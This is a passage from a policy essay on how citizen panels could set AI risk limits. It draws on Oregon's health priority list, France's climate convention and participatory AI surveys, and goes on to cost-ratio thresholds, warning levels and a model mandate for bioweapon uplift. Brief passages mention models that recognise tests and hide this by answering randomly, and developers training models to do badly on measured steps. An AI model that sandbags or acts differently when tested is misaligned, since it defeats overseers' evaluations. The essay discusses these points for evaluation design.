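Commissioners corrected the result by hand in fewer than 5% of cases, compared with over 70% under the previous method. Outsiders could now recalculate most rankings and dispute particular scores. But much of the judgement had moved into the category weights. A treatment aimed at curing a fatal disease, with the same impact, effectiveness and need scores as schizophrenia, would score 40 × 16 × 3 × 1 = 1,920, about half of schizophrenia's total, because the commission weighted its category at 40 rather than 75. The commission wanted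 to encourage prevention and the management of chronic illness, which is a defensible aim, but the formula isn't evidence that the public would have chosen 40.

The "healthy life" score also changed meaning. In 2007, DiPrete and Coffman described it as the harm a condition would do if untreated. By 2013, the Oregon Health Authority defined it as the benefit of treatment compared with no treatment. A fatal disease that doctors can barely slow might score 10 under the earlier definition and 2 under the later one. With the other impact scores at zero, an effectiveness of 1 and a constant need for care, its total would fall from 400 to 80. Comparing only the formulas would not have revealed the change, because the label and the arithmetic stayed nearly the same.

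The new ranking looked very different from the old one, but DiPrete and Coffman expected almost the same treatments to go unfunded at the same level of spending. Judged by comparing acceptable criteria, the choice of method therefore mattered less to patients than one might expect from the argument about it. It would have mattered more if legislators had moved the funding line, since the two lists differed most in the order of treatments already covered.

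### Statements of intent and the end of the list

Medical codes, which insurers use to identify illnesses and procedures, can't express every distinction the commission wants to make. Oregon Revised Statutes' *Prioritized list of health services* therefore lets the commission add "statements of intent" to the list. These statements give direction on coverage where codes and clinical guidelines "cannot convey the intent of the commission". The commission can add a statement between its regular reviews, and no other state agency may alter the list.

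Someone who has to apply the list to an unusual patient can then consult the commission's purpose as well as the code. A laboratory could likewise learn from a statement attached to the bioweapon goal whether the panel cared about ratios or about the number of successful attackers. However, the Oregon statements record what the translator meant, since the people who attended the community meetings don't write them. Citizens also have only a small share of the commission's seats. The Oregon Health Authority's *Prioritized List Overview* says the body that took over in 2012 has 13 members, two of them consumer representatives. The original commission reserved four of its 11 seats for consumers and purchasers of health care.

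The list also lost much of its power over spending. An agreement with the federal government barred the state from cutting coverage by lowering the funding line, and the line has not moved since 2012. Criticism on disability grounds continued. In its *NCD Letter to Center for Medicaid and CHIP Services* (2022), the National Council on Disability complained that Oregon still used quality-adjusted life years, the measure that the first formula had relied on, three decades after the federal government had objected.

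Federal officials have told Oregon to stop, by 1 January 2027, using the list to decide coverage. According to the Oregon Health Authority's *Oregon Health Plan (OHP) Benefit Update Project*, the state will instead cover every medically necessary treatment within the categories it funds, nobody will lose benefits, and coverage will extend to more conditions, such as tension headaches and fibromyalgia.

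A bill to remove the list from state law failed in February 2026, after opposition from John Kitzhaber, the former governor who had led the plan's creation. He argues in Willamette Week's *John Kitzhaber Is Still Fighting for His Oregon Health Plan* (2026) that without the list, officials would have more power to shape benefits and would do so less publicly. The state replied that the commission would keep developing coverage guidance openly. The agency planned to make the required changes administratively, according to Willamette Week's *Bill to Alter Oregon Health Plan “Is Dead,” Sponsor Says* (2026).

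Patients gain from wider coverage, and the commission will keep holding public meetings. But ranking treatments on the list meant judging how important each was compared with others, which anyone could recognise as a question of values. Whether a treatment is "medically necessary" sounds like a question for doctors, though somebody still has to decide how much relief from headaches counts as a necessity. The public also had little say in whether to move away from the list. The Oregon Health Authority's *Benefit Update Project Workgroup Recommendations* (2025) records that the state asked the group how to do so, and that not all its members endorsed those terms.

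### France's promise to pass proposals on unfiltered

Members of the French Citizens' Convention for Climate were much closer to the drafting. From October 2019, 150 people chosen by lottery worked out how France could cut its greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030, in a spirit of social justice. President Emmanuel Macron promised to send their proposals "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or directly into regulations. A committee of legal experts helped members put their ideas into legal form, so, unlike Oregon's survey respondents, they could question a draft while they still remembered what they had meant by it.

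The convention adopted 149 proposals in June 2020, and Macron accepted all except a 110 km/h limit on motorways, a levy on dividends and a change to the preamble of the constitution. Ministers then rewrote many of the accepted proposals before parliament debated them, and parliament amended them further. The main result was the Climate and Resilience Law of August 2021, though some measures went into other legislation.

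| Subject | What the convention proposed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic flights | End them by 2025 where a low-carbon alternative takes under four hours | The 2021 law ended them where a train takes under two and a half hours |
| Heavy cars | Tax those over 1,400 kg | A budget law taxed those over 1,800 kg |
| Severe environmental damage | Create a crime of ecocide | The 2021 law created a lesser offence |
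| Constitution | Add that France "guarantees" the protection of the environment | The two houses of parliament disagreed over the verb, and the government dropped the change |

In the first two rows, the government kept the proposal but changed the cut-off. The fastest trains from Paris to Marseille take a little over three hours, so the citizens' rule would have covered flights on that route, but the law doesn't. An official could still count both the flight ban and the car tax as adopted, so the acceptance of 146 out of 149 proposals is weak evidence of how far the government had followed the convention.

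In the dispute over the constitution, the National Assembly voted for the word "guarantees", while the Senate preferred milder verbs because it feared that "guarantees" would expose the state to heavy legal duties. Both houses could claim to support protecting the environment, but they disagreed about what would count as failing to protect it. A translator of citizens' AI risk limits faces the same question when deciding what counts as "meaningful" uplift.

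Members met again in February 2021 to assess the government's response, when the bill was ready but parliament hadn't yet passed it. On average they gave the government 3.3 out of 10 for how well it had taken their proposals into account, and 2.5 for whether its decisions would bring France closer to the emissions target. Members had a stake in their own proposals, and elected legislators were entitled to disagree with them. The meeting had no power to send a measure back, but it let the public see how the people best placed to compare the request with the result judged it.

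Even if kept, the promise to send proposals to parliament without a filter would not have stopped parliament from changing them. Ministers made many of the changes before parliament saw the text. The legal committee was the official translator, but the proposals lost the most after it had finished its work.

### Over-reliance, from a survey to a test

In June 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked 1,000 Americans what they wanted from AI safety. The sample matched the national population in age, sex, income and region. Participants compared pairs of statements about making AI safe for the public and could add their own (Collective Intelligence Project, *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization*, 2023). OpenAI agreed to be a "committed audience", meaning it would attend a discussion, consider the findings and reply.

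Translation began before anyone voted, because the staff wanted to find risks that somebody could develop evaluations for and wrote their opening statements accordingly. Of the 136 statements in the final pool, 92 came from the staff and 44 from participants. The staff also removed statements they couldn't act on, such as one saying that humankind should not be dabbling in AI at all. They had published rules for this, and such a statement is of little use in a survey about how to make AI safe. But because it was removed, the results could not show how many participants would have supported it.

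The participants still changed the agenda, since they wrote all five of the top-ranked statements. *AI Risk Prioritization* (2023), by the Citizens Foundation, whose platform hosted the survey, cites this as evidence that the public expanded an expert agenda rather than simply approving it. That is fair, but two-thirds of the statements came from staff, so participants spent much of their time choosing among other people's concerns.

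The winning statement was that people should fully understand what AI systems are and how they work, and that over-reliance on something they don't understand is "a huge concern". It beat the next statement, a call for sufficient regulation, by 67 points to 66. Because it combined public understanding with over-reliance, the votes don't show which idea people supported. The project addressed the two separately, recommending better public information and evaluations for over-reliance.

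The staff had to define over-reliance before anyone could evaluate it. Drawing on a discussion with six participants, they settled on three elements: people taking less part in decisions, accepting a model's answers uncritically and neglecting other sources of information. They suggested measuring how often people believe a false claim from a model compared with the same claim from a person. This comparison gives a laboratory a baseline but no cut-off. Only those six of the 1,000 participants could comment on the recommendations.

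The survey also fitted its original purpose less well than the staff had hoped. The highest-ranked categories were oversight, understanding and governance, which all concern how institutions handle risk. The highest-ranked specific risk was misuse, which included help with making weapons. The staff acknowledged that the main concerns went beyond what evaluations could cover and added policy recommendations. If they had kept to their plan, they would have reported a list of model tests even though people were mostly asking for better supervision of companies.

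OpenAI responded, as it had promised. It agreed that over-reliance needed more thorough evaluation and clearer explanation, and pointed to its existing work, including the discussion of the problem in the GPT-4 system card. It did not commit to a particular test, a date or a result that would stop a release.

OpenAI's closest later step came in October 2025, when it said it would add emotional reliance, meaning an unhealthy attachment to a chatbot, to its standard safety tests for new models. It presented this as part of its work on users' mental health, not as an answer to the 2023 survey. Participants in the 2023 discussion had worried about losing the ability to think critically and about trusting wrong answers. A model could pass a test for emotional reliance and still do badly on these problems, although both kinds of problem are called reliance.

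### Rewriting the public's rules for a model

Also in 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project tried to put public views directly into a model. Anthropic trains its models partly with a constitution, a written list of principles that a model uses to judge and improve its own answers. About 1,000 Americans submitted 1,127 proposed rules for an AI system's behaviour and cast 38,252 votes on one another's suggestions.

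Staff then removed duplicates and irrelevant statements and merged similar ideas. Participants had mostly written that an AI "should" do something, but the training method compares two possible answers, so staff rewrote these statements as instructions to choose the response that best fits a description.

Rewriting a rule as a comparison between responses can turn a limit into a preference. Suppose participants write that an AI should never help anyone make a weapon, and the instruction becomes "choose the response that helps least with making a weapon". If both responses help, the model learns to prefer the less helpful one, and the instruction provides no way to mark both as failures. Further training can reduce the problem, but anyone reading only the rewritten principle would not know that the original was absolute.

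Aggregation removed other views, because the staff kept statements that had support across the different groups of voters and left out those that divided them, such as those on whether an AI should put the common good ahead of individual liberty. This stopped a majority from imposing its view on a minority, which had been the trouble with Oregon's survey. It also kept the hardest trade-offs out of the constitution. If a panel were asked how many useful models it would delay to stop one dangerous model, it might divide in the same way, and a rule that keeps only consensus would then leave the translator to decide.

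About half of the public's constitution overlapped with Anthropic's. Anthropic trained one model on each and found that the model trained on the public version showed less bias across nine social categories and performed about as well on language and mathematics. It published both the participants' votes and the finished principles, so outsiders could check the editing. The public version remained an experiment, but when Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it reported that it had added a principle on disability rights from this research to the constitution it used.

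In 2025, OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in many countries to judge its models' answers to difficult requests. It compared their preferences with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, and found that the two usually matched. OpenAI turned the disagreements into possible amendments and decided which to accept.

Some participants were willing to let models write political material tailored to particular people. OpenAI declined to allow this because it feared large-scale political targeting. Others wanted models to be allowed to write erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI accepted in principle but postponed until it had done more research and product work.

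In both cases OpenAI was more cautious than the participants who had asked for the change, so a developer's refusal doesn't always serve its commercial interest. OpenAI also gave reasons, so readers could tell a rejected suggestion from an overlooked one. But it had chosen the requests that people judged, interpreted their disagreements and decided which amendments to accept. If the public had asked for a stricter limit that would delay a product, OpenAI would have made that decision too.

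## Instructions a panel can write in advance

Oregon's commissioners and OpenAI's staff had to settle questions that nobody had put to the public, such as whether small benefits for many people should outweigh a large benefit for one. A panel on AI risk can answer some such questions itself, before any expert writes a criterion. Its members don't need to know biology to decide whom they want to protect, what experts should compare the model with, or which mistake would be worse. If they write their answers down, a translator can't choose differently without openly departing from the instructions.

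### People, harms and the baseline

The panel should name the people and harms it means, because how experts count harm can change the result. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, notes that people may accept different levels of risk depending on whether they count deaths or lost quality of life. Damage that a rich country could withstand might be catastrophic in a poorer one. A panel could tell experts to count deaths and lasting illness anywhere in the world, and to report the risk to the worst-affected group as well as the average.

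People often express a limit by naming something familiar. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reported that 94% of Australians surveyed expected AI to meet the safety standards of aviation. *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (University of Queensland, 2026) gives the survey's sample size as 933 people and aviation's risk of death as 1 in 30 million per flight, or about 150 deaths a year.

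For AI, those two figures would lead to very different limits. If a chatbot held a billion conversations a day, each with a 1-in-30-million risk of causing a death, about 33 people would die every day, or roughly 12,000 a year. That is roughly 80 times aviation's total. A panel that wants AI to be as safe as flying therefore has to say whether it means per use or per year.

A panel can set the baseline with a plain instruction, such as "Compare the model with what people could do using books and the internet, without any generative AI." It can add "Earlier AI models may never become part of the comparison" to keep those models from raising the baseline. Experts could still update the baseline as textbooks and websites improve. The rule matters most for models that anyone can download. As the Berkeley recommendations explain, a company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers but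 can't recall one that people already have. If downloadable models counted towards the baseline, they would raise it permanently.

### Which mistake is worse

Testers can miss a danger or raise a false alarm. Suppose that a missed danger costs M, a false alarm costs F, and the probability that the model is dangerous is p. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, because it is a mistake only if the model is harmless. Doing nothing has an expected cost of p × M. Acting is therefore the better choice when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to:

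p > F / (F + M)

*Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) gives an example in which a false alarm costs 20 and a miss costs 80. If the probability that the problem is real is 0.30, acting has an expected cost of 0.70 × 20 = 14 and not acting has an expected cost of 0.30 × 80 = 24, so acting is better. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) uses the same formula to decide which cybersecurity alerts deserve attention.

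| The panel's view | Calculation | Act once the probability of danger exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| A missed danger is 4 times as bad as a false alarm | 1 / (1 + 4) | 20% |
| A missed danger is 99 times as bad as a false alarm | 1 / (1 + 99) | 1% |

If "dangerous" means that a model at least doubles novices' success, a rough calculation from the Hong trial's post-hoc estimate gives about a 13% chance that the models tested meet that definition on a typical task. A panel that chose 99 would act on that result, but one that chose 4 would not.

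Nobody appears to have tested how consistently lay people can give such a ratio, but a panel can check its own answers by asking the question in two ways:

- How many harmless models would you delay to stop one dangerous one?
- Suppose some of 100 models are dangerous and nobody can tell which. How many would have to be dangerous before you would delay them all?

Someone who answers 99 to the first question should answer about 1 to the second. If they answer 20 to the second, that implies a ratio of 4, and they can reconsider.

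A panel may need only a rough ratio. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), a study of how to allocate donated kidneys, reports results for seven ratios fixed in advance, from 0.1 to 9. Officials could report an AI model's results the same way. In the Hong example, the verdict changes at a ratio between 6 and 7, so members whose answers ranged from 20 to 200 would all reach the same verdict. If their answers ranged from 3 to 30, they would need to discuss the ratio further.

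Some members may refuse to give a ratio because they think nothing could justify risking a pandemic. The Berkeley recommendations treat intolerable risks similarly, but call for regulators to weigh benefits against risks below that level. Setting M to infinity would make the formula's cut-off zero, and because no test can show that the probability of danger is zero, the rule would block every model. These members could instead name a probability small enough to ignore.

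The ratio also depends on the response, because adding unnecessary filters to a harmless model does much less damage than withholding it from doctors and researchers. A panel could therefore judge a missed danger 99 times as bad as needless safeguards, but only 4 times as bad as needlessly withholding a model. The developer would then have to add safeguards once the chance of danger exceeded 1%, and withhold the model once the chance that it was dangerous even with safeguards exceeded 20%. On the Hong result, the 13% chance of danger would require safeguards. The chance of danger with safeguards can't be higher than that, so the developer could still release the model.

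### When evidence is missing

Testers sometimes can't supply a reliable probability for the formula, so the panel should decide in advance what happens then. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that in 2025 several developers applied stronger safeguards because they couldn't rule out that their models had crossed a threshold. A panel could make that precaution a standing rule.

Clean test results may also prove less than they appear to. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how far a run of harmless answers should change a tester's mind. The next table applies Kaur's formula to a model that, before testing, seems equally likely to give harmful answers at the rate shown or at half that rate. It lists how many harmless answers in a row would bring the probability of the higher rate down to the panel's cut-off.

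| Higher rate of harmful answers | Questions for a 20% cut-off | Questions for a 1% cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 280 | About 910 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 2,800 | About 9,200 |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 277,000 | About 919,000 |

The stricter cut-off takes about 3.3 times as many questions, while testing for a harm that is a thousand times rarer takes about a thousand times as many. Kaur concludes that for very rare harms, no question set of practical size can show that a model is safe, so developers need other kinds of evidence. Skilled testers may do better. If they could get harmful help from 90% of dangerous models but only 10% of safe ones, three failed attempts would be enough for the 1% cut-off. Kaur made up those percentages as an illustration, and nobody knows the real ones for bioweapons.

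When a trial's interval includes the limit, the Berkeley recommendations call for more testing with a larger sample. A panel should add that safeguards stay on during this testing, or the developer could release an unprotected model before it ends. The panel could also treat a refusal to give testers access as a failed test, so that a developer gains nothing by withholding evidence.

Another gap arises when a model can recognise a test. The Berkeley researchers tentatively suggest treating a model as an intolerable risk if it can tell tests from real use at least 60% of the time, unless there is strong evidence that it is aligned with its developers' intentions. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. They concede that a model could hide this ability by answering at random. A panel might prefer a milder rule, under which testers ignore low scores from a model that can recognise tests but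 still count high ones.

### Cases that must pass or fail

Many people find it easier to judge an example than to define "meaningful". A panel could attach a few invented results to its goal and say which should fail, much as Oregon's commission attached statements of intent to its list. Each row below describes 1,000 novices attempting a task.

| Case | Succeed without the model | Succeed with the model | Panel's verdict |
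|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 40 | Fail |
| B | 400 | 600 | Fail |
| C | 400 | 410 | Pass |

Experts could then reject any criterion that gives a different verdict. This would exclude a rule that tests only for a doubling, which passes case B, and Amazon's ten-point minimum, which passes case A.

A rule that fails a model for either doubling the success rate or raising it by ten points gets all three right, and so does a rule that fails any model adding two points or more. The two rules give different results for a model that raises the number of successes from 400 to 430, so the experts can ask the panel about that case next.

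### Warning levels before the limit

Testers can't ethically try out the whole process of making a weapon, so verdicts tend towards "not crossed". To show that a model has crossed the line, testers need evidence about every step, but anyone who thinks it hasn't can point to one step where the evidence is missing or doubtful.

Suppose there are six steps, a model can help a novice through all of them, and testers have a 90% chance of confirming each. If the results are independent, testers will confirm all six only 53% of the time (0.9⁶). If they can't test one step at all, they will never confirm that the model has crossed the line. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* finds that most existing tests cover the steps that depend on information, while some of the later and most consequential steps have no agreed tests.

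This can happen without bad faith. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 fell short of its threshold for novel weapons but introduced protective measures anyway. The decision was cautious, but the company made it.

One proposal is to keep the final limit and add earlier warning levels based on things testers can measure, such as how long novices take to finish a step or how often a specialist has to correct them. For example, if novices using the model finished a step in half the time, the developer would have to add certain safeguards or explain publicly why that step didn't matter. Partial evidence would then count in favour of acting, and the developer would have to make the case for not acting.

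In March 2025 Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed Google's own early warning level for help with cyberattacks, though not the main threshold, and it sped up its work on safeguards. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, welcomed the disclosure but called it "chilling" that Google alone decided where the threshold was, whether the model had crossed it and what to do. A panel could keep the early warning but set the threshold and decide the response itself, instead of leaving those decisions to the company.

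Warning levels will cause more false alarms, because a large improvement in one step may hardly change the chance of completing all the steps. They should therefore trigger responses that do little harm if the alarm is false, such as further tests or stronger filters.

### Risk tiers and the Berkeley recommendations

Risk tiers are levels of risk, each tied to a response. In *Risk Tiers*, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) report on an expert meeting that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative held to discuss them. Their example has four tiers: acceptable, risky, dangerous and unacceptable. The tier depends on the likelihood and severity of harm. They suggest that an 85% chance of minor harm and a 1% chance of serious harm might both be acceptable, while a 95% chance of minor harm and a 5% chance of serious harm might both be unacceptable. Panel members could discuss combinations like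 these without running a test.

Where nobody can put numbers on a risk, Caputo and colleagues recommend defining the tiers by scenarios, with a fully realised disaster as the top tier and partial signs of it as the lower ones. They also want safety buffers, so that measurement error doesn't put a borderline model in too low a tier. The buffers would be larger where measurement is poor or the potential harm is greater, which would give developers a reason to measure more accurately. They think public deliberation and governments should decide how much risk society accepts, but they don't specify the process. A panel's tiers could replace those that developers set for themselves under the EU's Code of Practice.

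Citizens may want to change the EU AI Act's tiers. Lima, Gil Gasiola and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Citizens Agree with the EU AI Act?* that people might support minimum standards for AI systems in general instead. A panel could combine the two by requiring some basic safeguards even in the lowest tier.

The Berkeley researchers offer actual numbers, which a panel could use as a first draft. They would treat a model as an intolerable risk if, at any relevant stage of an attack, it had one of these effects:

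| What testers measure | Intolerable increase |
|---|---|
| An attacker's chance of success | 25 percentage points or more |
| The accuracy or completeness of a plan, from 0 to 100% | 25 percentage points or more |
| Performance compared with experts | Half the gap between novices and experts, if that is at least 10 points |

If scores in Anthropic's 2025 planning trial ran from 0 to 100%, Claude Opus 4's gain of 38 points would have exceeded the Berkeley limit, but Claude Sonnet 4's gain of 17 points would not have. Both models still passed under Anthropic's own cut-offs.

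A panel that agreed with cases A and B would still have to amend the recommendations, because the models in those cases add 3 and 20 points and would both pass the 25-point threshold. Even a model that raised an attacker's chance of success from 1% to 20% would pass. The researchers describe the threshold as roughly equal to an earlier warning level of Anthropic's, so a panel that adopted it unchanged would be accepting a number close to one a developer had already chosen.

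The recommendations also leave open whether a model passes if the average estimate is below the limit, or only if the top of the interval is too. The panel's ratio between the two mistakes would help settle that. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* finds the evidence too thin to support any numerical limit for biological risk, which is a good reason to treat the figures as provisional. The researchers ask for thresholds that are "good, not perfect".

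### A model mandate for the bioweapon goal

The mandate below fits on about a page. Its numbers are only illustrative.

1. **Goal.** A model must give no meaningful uplift to novice bioweapon makers. We want to prevent deaths and lasting illness anywhere in the world.
2. **Novices.** Test people with no science education and people with up to two years of university biology, and report the groups separately. The model must meet our limit for both. If it gives trained biologists much more help, tell us, because we have not set a limit for them.
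3. **Baseline.** Compare the model with books and the internet, without generative AI. Never add earlier AI models to the baseline, whoever made them.
4. **Cases.** If the number of successful novices in every 1,000 rises from 10 to 40, or from 400 to 600, the model fails. If it rises from 400 to 410, the model passes. Your criterion must give these verdicts. Ask us about any other result on which two reasonable criteria disagree.
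5. **Safeguards.** We would rather add needless safeguards to 99 harmless models than leave them off one dangerous model. Require safeguards once the chance that a model would fail exceeds 1%.
6. **Withholding a model.** We would needlessly withhold four harmless models to stop one that is dangerous despite its safeguards. Withhold a model once the chance of this exceeds 20%.
7. **Missing evidence.** If you can't estimate the chance in item 5, require safeguards and run a larger test. Ignore low scores if the model may have recognised the test. If the developer refuses you access, withhold the model.
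8. **Warning levels.** Propose measurable warning signs for each step you can test safely, and explain in plain words why each one matters. We will approve or reject them.
9. **Changes.** You may replace a test that has gone out of date. Only a panel may change items 1 to 7.

Experts would still choose the harmless tasks, decide how many people to test and estimate the probabilities. These choices can also affect a verdict, but the cases and cut-offs would limit how much.

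### Can such instructions work?

Any instruction that names a particular test or model will probably need replacing within a year or two. Vague wording goes out of date too. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* cites Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.7, which acknowledged that many models already gave "significant help" with novel weapons if readers took the company's threshold "at face value". Anthropic thought this reading too literal and changed the wording the next month. Instructions about values should last longer, because members' view of which mistake is worse doesn't depend on the latest model. That view may still change after an attack, or if society starts to lose more from withholding models.

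Having no written limit is also risky. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated attack on a company network in 2 of 10 attempts. OpenAI had a written threshold for cyberattacks, judged that the model had crossed it and added safeguards. Claude Mythos Preview completed the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts, but Anthropic's policy, which had dropped its cyber category two months earlier, didn't require the company to respond. Anthropic could still choose to add safeguards.

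Developers may also game a published limit. If a model fails the test when it doubles novices' success, a company can aim for 1.9 times, or train the model to do badly on the steps that testers measure. Safety buffers make it less useful to land just below the limit. Experts can keep the test tasks secret while publishing the mandate, because the mandate's cases describe results, not tasks. Keeping the limit secret would prevent some gaming, but then citizens couldn't check the verdicts against it.

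The most serious objection is that the mandate may require judgements that lay members can't make. They can probably say whom to protect, what belongs in the baseline and what should happen when a developer refuses access. Setting a ratio between two mistakes is harder, so members should answer that question in more than one way. Warning levels are harder still, because members can't tell whether halving the time for one step matters without knowing how the steps depend on one another. The mandate therefore leaves experts to propose the levels.

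Members could also try out a draft before voting on it. Experts would apply it to old results for models no longer in use, so that no pending release depended on the answer, and show which models would have failed. If nearly every model failed, or none did, members could change the draft's numbers before anyone had to follow them.

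## Checks on the finished criteria and on later changes

Even if a panel writes its instructions carefully, its members can only learn how the experts understood them by looking at the result. Oregon's commissioners found the flaw in their first formula when they read the ranking it produced. A panel can check a draft criterion the same way, and other people can check the parts its members can't judge.

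### Returning the draft to the panel

The experts describe some invented models in a sentence each, and members decide whether each one should pass. Members see the draft's verdicts only after they have decided, because people who already know the official verdict may go along with it.

The draft in this example gives novices harmless laboratory tasks for eight weeks. A model fails if it doubles the number who succeed or adds 100 successes for every 1,000 novices.

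| Invented model | Draft's verdict | What a member who disagrees has noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Two novices in 1,000 succeed instead of one | Fail | The doubling rule may be too strict when success is very rare |
| Novices succeed no more often, but finish in two weeks instead of eight | Pass | The draft ignores speed |
| English-speaking novices gain nothing, but Spanish-speaking ones gain a lot | Pass | The testers recruited only English speakers |
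| Novices do no better in the laboratory, but the model helps them to obtain materials | Pass | The draft leaves out an earlier step |

Raising these objections requires no statistics, and each one points the experts to a specific choice they made. But a short list of profiles can miss a mistake. If the panel would disagree with the draft in one realistic case out of ten, ten randomly picked profiles have a 65% chance of including such a case, and thirty have a 96% chance. Experts are also unlikely to think of cases that their own draft overlooks, so people outside the drafting team should write some of the profiles.

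A procedure from West Germany used a similar comparison between a rule and people's own judgement. Renn, Webler and colleagues (1993), in *Public Participation in Decision Making*, describe its three steps:

1. Interest groups list the values and criteria that matter to them.
2. Researchers turn the criteria into measurable indicators, which the groups have to approve. Experts then rate each policy option on each indicator.
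3. Groups of about 25 randomly chosen citizens weigh the criteria against one another and judge the options. They may add criteria but not delete any.

In the third step, the researchers calculate which option each citizen's own weights favour. If it differs from the option the citizen prefers overall, the researchers ask them to think about why, but never use the calculation to overrule their preference.

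Citizens in this procedure judge real options themselves, while their judgement on AI has to be applied later, through a criterion, to models that don't exist yet. They also don't approve the indicators, so under the same procedure developers and biosecurity groups would approve the laboratory tasks for the bioweapon goal before any panel member saw them. Renn and colleagues kept interest groups away from rating and weighing because the groups could act strategically in both tasks. They could do the same when approving an AI test, since the choice of test can decide the verdict. A panel could still borrow the rule that citizens can't delete an interest group's concern, which would stop them from overlooking a minority.

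Their evidence comes mainly from a German study of energy policy that began in 1982. Thirteen interest groups produced 141 criteria, about 30 experts rated the options, and 24 citizen panels each met for four days. The panels unanimously rejected the option with the highest energy supply. The project's scientific advisers valued the first two steps, the criteria and the expert ratings, but some doubted that untrained people could process complex data. Only 20% of the people invited took part.

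A smaller trial in New Jersey, which finished in 1989, gives a better reason for showing citizens the draft. It dealt with whether to spread sewage sludge on a university's research farm. The experts were convinced that residents would worry about smell, traffic and polluted groundwater, but residents cared most about their community becoming known as a waste dump and about long-term damage to farmland. Experts could similarly misjudge what a panel means by "meaningful".

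The New Jersey residents also rejected the procedure. They met without the researchers and recommended against the project, which the university then withdrew. Renn and colleagues concluded that organisers should discuss the agenda with participants beforehand. They also warned that panels are badly suited to yes-or-no decisions, because members tend to take the easy option and object. This is a reason to ask members about a range of invented models instead of one company's pending release.

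The German panels usually met again for an evening about two months later to comment on the draft report. Reviewing a criterion would probably take a weekend, and some members would not come back. Others may change their minds when they see the profiles. The experts should record "you misunderstood us" separately from "we now think differently", because a change of mind changes the goal.

### Rival translations

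A panel could give the same goal and instructions to two teams that don't communicate. Each team writes a criterion, and somebody applies both to the same models. If the verdicts differ, each team explains its verdict to the panel in plain words.

Research on statistical analysis suggests the teams would often differ. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams the same records of football players and referees and asked whether referees were more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. The teams reported odds ratios from 0.89 to 2.93, where 1 means no difference and 2 means the odds of a red card are twice as high for dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not.

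The next table shows how often a few randomly picked teams would have disagreed, calculated from these results. In the middle column, the verdict is whether a team's result was significant. In the last column, a result fails if it is 2 or more, as only two of the 29 teams reported.

| Number of teams | Chance of a split verdict on significance | Chance of a split verdict on a doubling |
|---|---|---|
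| 2 | 44% | 13% |
| 3 | 67% | 20% |
| 5 | 87% | 32% |

Two teams would have agreed about significance more often than not, even though almost a third of all the teams reached the opposite conclusion from the rest. A panel therefore learns much more from a disagreement than from an agreement. Based on the table, a second team also seems most useful when results are likely to fall near the cut-off.

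Hiring better experts might not help much. Results varied about as much among the teams with the most statistical expertise as among the others, and analysts' ratings of one another's methods did not explain the differences.

In *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed?* (2021), Auspurg and Brüderl argue that the spread came mainly from an unclear research question. If so, having rival teams translate a panel's goal would be a good way to find the vague phrase in it, and clarifying that phrase would bring the teams' results closer together. But a clear question may not be enough. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), researchers gave AI systems a dataset, a hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate, and separate runs still often reached opposite verdicts.

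The football analysts all had the same data. Teams writing criteria would have more room to differ, because they would also choose the novices, the tasks and the baseline. On the other hand, organisers of many-team projects may pick subjects on which researchers disagree about the best method, which would make the results vary more than usual.

The football project took 20 months. The Association for Psychological Science's *How Researchers Can Find Different Results Using the Same Data* mentions a less demanding alternative, in which one team runs every defensible analysis and reports how the results vary. AI systems could also act as extra teams. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) reports that 150 AI agents, working separately on six questions about financial markets, disagreed much as human teams had.

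Agents bring their own bias, and a reader may not notice it. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) found that giving agents different personas was enough to make them draw opposing conclusions from the same data, in line with each persona's beliefs. Yet 86% of the agents' reports passed a separate AI review of their methods, and a majority of human experts passed 78%. A reviewer who reads one finished criterion may likewise find nothing wrong with it, while a rival criterion would reveal that its writers had made a choice. Rival teams can still share a blind spot, especially when so few people are qualified to do the work.

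To handle disagreements between experts, Renn's procedure has groups of three or four rate the same options, and the groups furthest from the middle have to defend their ratings to everyone. The organisers then reshuffle the groups and repeat the process until the answers stop changing. Rival translators could do this after handing in their drafts, and the panel would settle any remaining disputes. They should not talk to each other before then, because that could hide their differences from the panel. In the football study, the analysts' beliefs about the answer moved closer together after they discussed all the teams' approaches and results.

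### A written trail

Panel members can judge verdicts, but they can't tell whether a laboratory task is a fair stand-in for making a weapon. Other specialists can, if the translators write down how they got from each phrase of the goal to each test. A safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough, works in a similar way. It divides a large claim into smaller ones and attaches evidence to each. The trail for the bioweapon goal might begin like this:

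| Phrase | Translators' choice | Reason | Reconsider if |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Novice" | People with no science education and people with up to two years of university biology, reported separately | The panel's instructions | Likely attackers turn out to have different training |
| "Uplift" | Success in laboratory tasks within eight weeks | Written answers may exaggerate practical help | A longer trial reverses a verdict |
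| "No meaningful" | The model may neither double successes nor add 100 per 1,000 | The panel's pass and fail cases | Members reject the verdict on a new case |

Every cut-off needs a stated reason, even an unflattering one such as "we could afford only 150 participants", so that critics can dispute the reason without guessing at it.

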